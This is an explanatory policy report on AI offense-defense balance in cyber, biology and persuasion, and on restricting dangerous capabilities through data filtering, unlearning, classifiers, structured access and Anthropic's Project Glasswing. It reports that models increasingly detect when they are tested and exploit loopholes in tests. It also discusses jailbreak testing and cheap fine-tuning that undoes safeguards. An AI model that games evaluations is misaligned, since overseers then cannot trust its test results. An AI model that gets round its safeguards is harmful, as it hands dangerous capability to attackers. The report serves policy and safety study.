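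By December 2026, AISI had a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI gave the models an objective and no further guidance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

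Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company network in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against helping with attacks. The network's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services from the start, although they had no passwords. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over this kind of network from inside, but weak evidence about whether they could get in from outside.

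In other respects, the test may understate the danger. AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better supporting software, a larger budget or a skilled person steering the model could improve the results. A real attacker might have any of these, but would also have to avoid detection by the people watching the network.

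Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, offers a partial check because some of its tests use real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63% for GPT-6 Astra on challenges that Irregular rates easy, 15% and 30% on medium ones, and 17% and 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier, elite. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for AI. The improvement between the two models is large, but smaller than the jump from no successes to complete success on Zero Energy would suggest.

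### How fast the skill is growing

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. Length here means the time a human expert would need, which AISI estimates from timed attempts for over a third of the tasks and from experts' guesses for the rest. It then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

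In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The length grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

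The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly robust. Leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and figures from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI progress in software engineering, imply 4.2 months for software tasks. Progress since then is less certain because the test is too easy for the newest models. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process, so the test can't measure how far the model's abilities exceed these tasks.

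### What AI adds for attackers

Criminals and spies broke into company networks long before they had AI, mostly by well-known routes. Among large organizations in Britain, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a weakness in a public-facing application or remote-access service, according to a National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) figure reported in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC, the British government's cybersecurity agency, expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient and to let them operate on a larger scale, but not to change their goals much.

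Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned in November 2026 of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports his explanation that organizations have tolerated weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit in bulk. He did not think AI had invented new ways to attack. On this account, AI helps attackers mainly by making labor cheaper, which lets gangs target companies that were previously too small to be worth the effort.

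The Zero Energy result, published four weeks later, complicates Horne's account. The models devised their own techniques on a network where nobody had planted a weakness. If they can do the same on real networks, attackers would get new methods as well as more attempts. So far, though, the evidence for this comes largely from one simulated network.

Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These show that attackers use AI, but not whether they would have succeeded without it. AISI's test also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The best argument that AI helps attackers substantially is therefore economic. If an attack that once took an expert days now costs $168 in computing, at least some attackers will very likely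 launch more of them.

Only someone who can run the model without its safeguards can get that price. Other attackers could try to get around the safeguards or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, expects open-weight models with comparable cyber skills during 2027, according to Help Net Security. These models may also be cheap to run. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, at $46 a run instead of $85.

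### Where defenders gain and where they fall behind

Lohn lists among defenders' advantages that they determine the digital terrain and can observe their own networks. A company decides what software it runs and which machines may communicate, while an intruder has to discover this from inside. AI could strengthen both advantages by looking for unneeded connections and by reading activity logs overnight, when a small company has no staff on duty. A software maker can also run a flaw-finding model on its own code before release, when no attacker has seen it.

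Lohn lists the defense's need for reliability and its greater bureaucracy among the attackers' advantages. An attacker can use a tool that fails half the time, but a hospital can't install a patch that fails even occasionally on a machine that keeps patients alive. The hospital has to test the patch, may have to wait for the manufacturer's approval, and then has to find an hour when the machine is free. AI can write the patch in minutes, but it does much less to shorten the rest of this process.

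In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, warned that emerging AI capabilities could shift the cyber balance toward attackers. Defenders can benefit if they act quickly on the flaws AI finds, but organizations that patch slowly stay exposed to attackers who can use the same tools.

The NCSC now advises organizations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to disconnect or replace internet-facing systems that they can't patch or monitor. Few organizations are likely to manage this soon. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh acknowledged that the advice was not new and said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Organizations that have ignored the advice for ten years probably have reasons that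 will remain even as attackers improve, such as equipment they can't afford to replace.

An organization's size is an imperfect guide to how it will fare. Lohn notes that small organizations cannot afford large security teams, but that big technology firms repair vulnerabilities and monitor networks for their clients. A dentist whose records are held by a competent cloud company may benefit from AI-assisted defense without doing anything, while a much larger water utility with twenty-year-old controllers may benefit very little.

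Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expects a bad period followed by a better one. The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’* reports his worry that AI will reveal more weaknesses than organizations can sort through and repair. Those that can't use AI for defense would suffer most, but he thinks the country will end up "in a far better situation". This resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's offensive-then-defensive pattern. The flaws that companies have fixed through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, suggest that well-staffed firms are already gaining. There is little evidence on how long the bad period will last, though its length matters a great deal for policy.

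On this evidence, spreading these cyber capabilities today would probably help attackers against organizations that patch slowly, but it would probably also help large software makers at least as much as their attackers. Because the organizations that patch slowly include hospitals and utilities, the average effect is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a capability.

### Biology: answering questions and doing experiments

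AISI reports that models now score far above the 38% that people with doctorates or similar experience achieved on its biology questions. A harder test, the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), has 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists who could search the internet averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored about 44% and did better than 94% of the experts.

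Such scores are evidence that models know more than what is in textbooks. But the person who wrote the question has already noticed that something went wrong and described it clearly. A beginner in a laboratory may not notice the problem, and must carry out even the right advice by hand. AISI likewise calls knowledge "far from sufficient" to match the help a trained researcher can give in the laboratory, though its tests also show considerable progress in planning and troubleshooting.

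*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in practice. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks that together resembled a virology procedure. Both groups could use the internet, so the comparison measured what AI added to an ordinary search. The main outcome was completing the core tasks of the whole procedure, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the group without AI did.

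These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. If AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial this small would have found a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The results make a very large effect unlikely, such as AI enabling most beginners to finish, but they can't rule out a doubling.

Hong and colleagues got more information by looking at the five tasks separately. The AI group did better on four of them. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could plausibly range from a moderate hindrance to a more than twofold improvement. They also chose this analysis after the trial, when researchers have more freedom to pick a method that yields an interesting answer. The estimate justifies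 running a larger trial, but it gives only weak support for a confident claim of uplift.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and its result may not apply to later ones. Later models give better advice, and in cyber, models went from never solving Zero Energy to always solving it in one generation. A weak result from an older model is therefore little reassurance about its successors. But if the participants failed mainly because of clumsy technique, better advice may not have helped them much. The trial also provides no evidence about trained biologists, who might make better use of the models but need them less.

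### Developers' own thresholds

AI companies set thresholds for biological risk in their safety policies and promise stronger protections once a model reaches them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, though it had not determined that the model needed them. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, while saying it had no definitive proof that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Neither company claimed to have found that AI can help an amateur build a weapon, though people sometimes cite these precautions as such findings.

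A company that grades its own model has mixed motives, because a finding below the threshold lets it avoid expensive safeguards, while a finding close to the threshold makes the product seem powerful. Outside evaluators can correct for some of this, but they too could miss a dangerous capability before release. Bengio and colleagues report that this risk has grown because models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A low score is therefore somewhat less reassuring than it used to be.

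### Why biological defenses come later

AI could also help biological defenders, for instance by designing vaccines or recognizing an unusual pathogen in sequencing data. But design is only a small part of the work. When Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within about two days. American regulators authorized the vaccine in December, so designing it instantly with AI would have made it available only about two days sooner.

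Most of those eleven months went into tests and production. Volunteers' immune systems needed time to respond, and the company had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the disease to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. A software maker can skip most of this because it can test a patch on a spare machine and withdraw it if it causes trouble. Doctors can't remove a vaccine after injecting it, so regulators reasonably demand more evidence first.

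AI may speed up parts of this process, perhaps by choosing better candidates or improving production. Governments could also do some of the slow work before an outbreak, when delays cause fewer deaths, by preparing vaccines against whole families of viruses.

Detection systems also have delays. A laboratory has to collect samples, such as wastewater, and sequence them, and it needs months of ordinary data before it can recognize anything unusual. An AI system that analyzes the results well doesn't help a city that has no sampling equipment. Even a good system detects an outbreak only after some people are infected, and officials then have to decide from an uncertain signal whether to close schools.

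Attackers also have to work with physical materials and equipment, which can fail. This probably explains much of why there is not yet clear evidence that beginners can do expert-level work with AI, even though it gives expert-level answers. It also gives defenders a chance to intervene before an attack, because companies that make DNA to order can check what customers are buying. But defenders would still face their own obstacles if AI removed the ones that remain for attackers. The case for restriction is therefore clearest in biology if uplift is real, though the direct evidence of uplift is weaker than many people suppose.

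### Persuasion

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues summarized experiments in which AI-generated content could be as persuasive as content written by people. Four months later, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are stronger evidence of persuasion, since reporting a changed opinion on a survey costs nothing.

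Participants in persuasion experiments have agreed to take part, but most people ignore strangers who want to change their minds. A propagandist may find it harder to get someone into a long conversation than to persuade them once it starts. AI does lower the cost of trying. A campaign that could send a hundred canvassers to knock on doors could instead use AI to talk to a million people at once, in their own languages, and tailor each conversation. Laboratory studies can't easily show whether many of those people would keep listening.

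The terms "offense" and "defense" fit persuasion less clearly than they fit hacking. A hospital that loses its records to a hacker has plainly been attacked, but a person who changes her mind about a tax after talking to a chatbot may have heard a good argument. The same persuasive skill could convince a frightened parent to vaccinate a child. A political argument also has no obvious defender, because both parties can use AI to persuade and each will regard the other's messages as the attack.

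The terms fit fraud much better. If a swindler uses AI to win a pensioner's trust, a bank can protect the victim by delaying an unusual payment, or a relative can call back on a known number. AI could help both sides, by holding a thousand convincing conversations for the swindler and by warning the bank about the resulting pattern of payments. Some defenses, such as payment delays, don't depend on the victim noticing the lie, so they work however persuasive the swindler is.

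Political uses of persuasive AI might be divided by whether they deceive people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), a study with nearly 77,000 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. If that holds generally, people who don't care about the truth may gain more from persuasive AI than people who do. Restricting deceptive political uses would still be dangerous, because somebody would have to decide which political claims are false, and a government with that power could use it against its critics. Requiring AI systems to identify themselves as AI would raise fewer difficulties than restricting which views they may promote.

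### The fields compared

The judgments below are about what would happen if current capabilities spread widely under current conditions.

| Field | Likely direction | Strength of the evidence | What would change the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: organizations that patch slowly or depend on old equipment | Toward attackers | Strong on models' skill in simulated networks. Weak on uplift in real attacks. | Models repeatedly failing against networks with active defenders, or repair times falling from weeks to hours. |
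| Cyber: large software makers and well-staffed organizations | Toward defenders, possibly after a bad period | Moderate. Some companies already report gains, but the long-term view rests on theory and officials' forecasts. | Attackers finding and using flaws faster than these organizations can repair them. |
| Biology | Toward attackers, if uplift is real | Strong on knowledge. Weak on laboratory uplift, with one small trial of mid-2025 models. | A larger trial with current models, or much faster testing and production of countermeasures. |
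| Persuasion: fraud | Probably toward attackers at first | Moderate on persuasive skill. Weak on losses to fraud. | Data on what victims lose, or banks showing that delays and checks stop most AI-assisted fraud. |
| Persuasion: politics | The terms fit poorly | Moderate on persuasive skill in experiments. Weak on effects in real campaigns. | Good evidence that AI consistently helps false claims more than true ones outside experiments. |

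## Can a general-purpose model be shared without its dangerous capabilities?

A single model may have all the capabilities compared in the table above, so a developer who wants to share only some of them needs a way to separate them. The developer can keep hazardous material out of the training data, alter the model after training, or control who uses the model and for what. Once the weights are public, only the first two methods still offer any protection, and the evidence so far suggests that people can cheaply reverse even those.

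### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

A language model gets most of its factual knowledge from its training text, so a developer can try to keep it ignorant of a subject by removing documents about it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology related to weapons but harmless enough to study openly. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. A list of keywords flagged about 8% of the documents. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every flagged document. In the looser version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and let some back in. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

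The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models without showing them the options side by side, and in this format the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower the models' scores on general knowledge, common sense, or high-school and college biology.

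Filtering is attractive mainly because it partly survives the release of the weights. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and protections that developers add after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, using 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the protection would take less than $100 of computing. This assumes that the person already has suitable text, which may be harder to get. The research dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used, together with related datasets and tests, cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly hazardous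 material would probably be harder to assemble.

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well, so a search tool could provide some of the information left out of a model's training. This is a smaller problem if the user could have found and understood the same passage without AI. If the model stays on the company's computers, this ability could even be useful, because the company could offer everyone the same filtered model and connect it to a library of dual-use research only for trusted users.

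The experiments used small models that were weaker than other open-weight models of their size. A much more capable model might work out more of the missing knowledge from what remained, and these tests could not measure that.

Filtering is also poorly suited to cyber capabilities, because a model learns to find flaws largely from the same code it learns to program from.

### Filtering biological models

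Some developers of specialized biological models also filter their training data. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes all animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes this exclusion as deliberate. The training data still includes the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, and some doctors hope to use these viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

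Maiwald and colleagues tested such filtering by training protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted how a mutation would affect a protein. The unfiltered models improved with size. The filtered models showed 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only about 36% on viral ones, with a 95% interval from 13% to 60%.

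The loss varied widely between viruses. Most of it was in predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed. A regulator who knew only that a developer had removed viral data would therefore know little about which viruses the model could still help with.

Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size, reaching about $80 for the largest model. Data is less of an obstacle than it was for O'Brien's language models, because biologists share protein sequences in public databases. Filtering also removes a useful ability, since vaccine designers want to know how a virus might mutate. A vaccine laboratory with some machine-learning skill could restore that ability at low cost, but so could a skilled attacker, which makes the filter weak protection.

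Maiwald and colleagues describe a newer alternative, in which developers train a model so that its dual-use knowledge collects in a small part of the weights, which they can delete before release. One round of training produces a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else, so vaccine researchers could still use the knowledge removed from the public version.

### Refusals and knowledge removal

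Refusal training is the most familiar protection that developers add after a model's initial training. They show the model many examples of harmful requests paired with polite refusals, and it learns to refuse similar requests. This teaches the model when to withhold dangerous knowledge but does not remove that knowledge.

Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model. In one method, circuit breaking, developers train the model so that hazardous topics scramble its internal processing. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking suppressed hazardous knowledge about as well as data filtering, with similarly small effects on general ability. It also stopped models from using an answer contained in a passage they were given, which filtering could not do. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

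People have circumvented all these kinds of protection, and further training has undone them in open-weight models, sometimes without any harmful intent. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model to its own paperwork could weaken the model's protections without knowing it. In O'Brien's tests, this kind of ordinary adaptation quickly eroded circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge.

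### Filters on inputs and outputs

Companies that keep the weights can also screen requests and answers with classifiers, which are AI systems separate from the model. Anthropic relied heavily on these when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like a distillation attempt, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told of the switch. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

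A filter can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one. The published evidence on misses comes from deliberate attempts to defeat the filters. Anthropic reports that one outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known tricks for getting around safeguards, and that the model complied with none. In over 1,000 hours, a program that paid outsiders to find weaknesses found no universal jailbreak, which is a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests. But AISI made progress toward one in a short initial test. Anthropic says that preventing such techniques completely is probably impossible, and it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people using them.

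These results give little information about how many harmful requests get past the filter in everyday use. The filter doesn't flag the requests it misses, so nobody can simply count them in the records.

Anthropic says Fable 5's filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. Most of these interventions were probably false alarms, because very few users are planning serious harm. Suppose a filter flags 5% of a million users, 10 of whom are planning serious harm. Even if it catches all 10, 49,990 of the 50,000 people it flags meant no serious harm. Cutting the false alarms by 85% would still leave about 7,500. Handing flagged requests to an older model is a sensible response to these odds, because it inconveniences innocent users much less than refusing their requests or suspending their accounts.

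The restrictions on Fable 5 affected biologists most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked so that people in other fields would not have to wait for a more precise filter. By August, a retrained filter had reduced biology-related interventions by about 85% in the company's own tests. The change mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

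More precise filters may not solve this problem, because harmful and beneficial work can involve the same steps. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to prevent. Another is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked everything resembling work on pathogens and toxins would block both. Anthropic also sets its filters to block some requests that are very likely harmless but close to the boundary. Anthropic widened this safety margin for Fable 5, which lets fewer harmful requests through but also blocks more harmless ones.

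In September, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new cyber filters produce 60% fewer false alarms. Part of this reduction came from a rule change that lets users ask the model to find software flaws, but not to write exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. The 60% figure does not separate the effect of this change from any improvement in the filters' accuracy.

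The same announcement contains a rare measurement of how much the filters reduce performance on useful work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of ordinary programming skill, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 60.9%. If the difference is not due to chance, the safeguards lowered the score by about five percentage points.

Filters are separate programs from the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machine without the filters.

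### Structured access

If the weights have to stay with the developer, the developer can decide what each user may do. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named this approach and proposed that developers let people interact with an AI system at arm's length, usually through a cloud service, instead of handing it over. The developer has to restrict how people use the system and prevent them from modifying or reverse engineering it to escape the restrictions. The proposal depends on treating software as a tool as well as information, because people can use a tool without being given it, whereas information can't be taken back once it is shared.

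In practice, structured access combines identity checks, logging and different permissions for different users. In November 2026, OpenAI described three levels in its program for cybersecurity work, now called Daybreak.

| Level | Who can get it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Code review, patching and general defensive work, with the usual safeguards. |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on some models, for defensive work such as analyzing malicious software. The strongest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their usual safeguards. |
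| Daybreak Red | Approved organizations | Fewer refusals on the strongest models and access to specialized cyber models, for authorized break-in tests and exploit development. |

The permissions depend on the model as well as the user. A security analyst with Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from the more capable Astra. Even a Red organization needs separate approval for the specialized model GPT-6 Cyber. Individuals who apply for Blue must verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key, which makes it harder for a thief to use a stolen account. They may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not share their access with customers.

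AI companies run similar programs for biology. OpenAI gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects after considering their biosafety and security controls, but still blocks anything associated with weapons. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its own life sciences program by September.

Logging helps Anthropic detect patterns that no single request would reveal, such as an attacker splitting a job into many innocent-looking pieces. In June, the company began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models. Customers objected, and in September it announced a system that stores the data on computers the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without retention. This improves their privacy but leaves Anthropic with less data for detecting attacks spread out over time.

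Identity checks can also exclude people who would use the model well. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes how a filter blocked Helton's security work on Claude, and how Anthropic approved him for dual-use work a few days after he registered. That wait is minor for a professional planning a project but could be serious for a hospital under attack. Volunteers who maintain free software and researchers at little-known universities may also find it harder than employees of a large security firm to prove that they are legitimate.

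### One model under two names

Anthropic now releases models through tiered access. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released together in June 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic put Fable on general sale with all its safeguards and provided Mythos, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The company did the same with version 5.1, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 two configurations of one model.

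A model called "Mythos" can still have restrictions. Anthropic said it planned to give biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards still in place. Its verification program for security professionals has several tiers. Anthropic limits one to 75 approved users by default and another to 25, and it forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data in every tier.

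The technique has practical advantages over data filtering. Anthropic trains only one model and can change which requests are restricted within weeks, as it did for medical questions in August. It can also give a virologist and a network engineer different permissions, whereas filtering the training data withholds the same knowledge from both. In more than 95% of sessions at launch, Fable's filters never intervened, and users got essentially the same performance as Mythos.

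But both versions contain the dangerous capability. Anyone who obtained Fable's weights would also have Mythos, so the arrangement depends on protecting the weights from theft and not publishing them. Separating the dual-use knowledge during training, as Maiwald and colleagues describe, could in principle produce a public version that lacks it, though someone might be able to train it back in.

### One request, different users

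Suppose someone asks a model to find a flaw in the login page of a clinic's appointment-booking software. The model points to a line of code and explains how it lets a person in without a password. The software's developer needs that answer to write a patch, but a thief who wants patient records needs it to get in. The question and answer can be word for word the same, so a filter that reads only the text can't distinguish the developer from the thief.

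The company running the model therefore needs other evidence, mainly about who is asking and whether they have permission to test the program. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The user asks for a working exploit, which a defender could use to test a repair. Under standard access, GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a site runs an affected version. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on.

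The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 refuses, even for the verified defender. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group with stronger verification, writes a program to attack the live site and, in OpenAI's example, successfully tests it on a local server. OpenAI says it trained that model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The three levels therefore differ largely in how far OpenAI trusts the user.

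Anthropic relies more on the type of task. Anyone may use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws, but it passes requests to write exploits or search compiled programs to a weaker model. Most commercial software reaches customers in compiled form, so the second restriction is probably there because a person who has the original source code is more often its author. Having the code is weak evidence of authorship for open-source software, since anyone can read it. Restricting exploit writing also gives only partial protection, because a skilled attacker who knows where a flaw is may be able to write the exploit without the model.

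Identity is also imperfect evidence of how someone will use a model. A fully credentialed employee may be planning to rob their employer, and an honest consultant may misunderstand which systems a client has authorized her to test. A company can verify a passport far more easily than permission to attack a particular website. OpenAI expects to broaden access as it gets better at checking who is using a model, what they are targeting and whether they have authorization. Until then, much depends on trusting what users say, with logs and the threat of losing access as safeguards.

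### Sharing outputs instead of the model

For some purposes, people need only a model's output. A clinic wants the flaws in its booking software fixed and has little interest in searching for them itself. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code and proposes patches for a person to review, now runs on Mythos 5.1. Customers can therefore benefit from the restricted model's skill without being able to use it however they like. OpenAI offers a similar product to selected maintainers of important open-source projects.

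A patch is safer to share than the model that wrote it, because the patch can't be used to break into other software. The developer can also test it once before sending it to everyone. But attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to learn what the patch fixed, then attack organizations that haven't installed it. The scanning service also needs its own controls, because a report on someone else's code would help an attacker.

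Biological outputs can be checked more thoroughly. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins to bind to 12 targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs, and sent the designs to two outside organizations for laboratory tests. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic says is typical. A developer could screen such designs for danger and share only those that pass, without giving anyone the ability to design a toxin. Vaccine designs could be shared the same way, though a design alone would do little for a country that cannot test and manufacture the vaccine.

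Some of a model's outputs are tools that can be used for both good and harm. Mythos 5.1 rewrote parts of seven open-source biology models, including Evo 2, so that they run up to 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic plans to publish the improvements, which could save academic laboratories money. Anyone who wants to misuse the models will get the same savings. That risk is probably acceptable, since the models were already public and the improvements don't change their outputs, but someone still needs to consider it when deciding whether to publish.

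Sharing outputs works best when one result serves many people, as a vaccine or a patch for a widely used program does. It works much less well when every user has a different problem. A teacher who wants a tutor in a minority language needs to use a model, and so does a hospital investigating strange activity on its network. The hospital could send its records to the model's owner, but a foreign ministry would be very unlikely to send the code that protects its communications. The owner would also decide which programs to repair and which diseases to work on first, so states that receive only outputs would still depend on the owner's priorities.

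## What happened when access to advanced cyber models was restricted in 2026?

In 2026, Anthropic and the US government tried a version of selective control by keeping the strongest hacking models from most people and giving them to chosen defenders. They did this without a treaty or an international body, and in June they quarreled over the arrangement.

### Who received Mythos

On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models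 soon, and wanted important software fixed before then.

The 11 launch partners were all American. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, for a total of about 50. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. There is a good case for starting with big software makers, since a fix from Microsoft protects everyone who installs the update, including people in countries with no partner. But these companies also already had the most security staff.

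On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organizations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

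Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Secrecy is useful here because attackers could use a list of members to identify organizations that might have hundreds of unrepaired flaws. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether Anthropic followed its own criterion.

The Financial Times obtained a partial list of countries, which Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. All are on good terms with the United States, all but India are rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America. The newspaper also reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received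 access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

### What defenders found and what they fixed

In six weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, the two most serious grades, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Most partners found hundreds each. Anthropic published little beyond the total because describing unrepaired flaws would help attackers, so the figure depends on the partners' own reports.

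The evidence on open-source software is better. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 projects and had six independent security firms check many of the results.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, by May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, nearly always at an outside firm | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
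| Reported to the people who maintain the software, some without a prior check | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but reviewers did not confirm its severity rating in more than a third of the cases they checked. Anthropic extrapolates from those cases to an estimate of nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which is reasonable if the cases are typical but too high if reviewers began with the most convincing ones.

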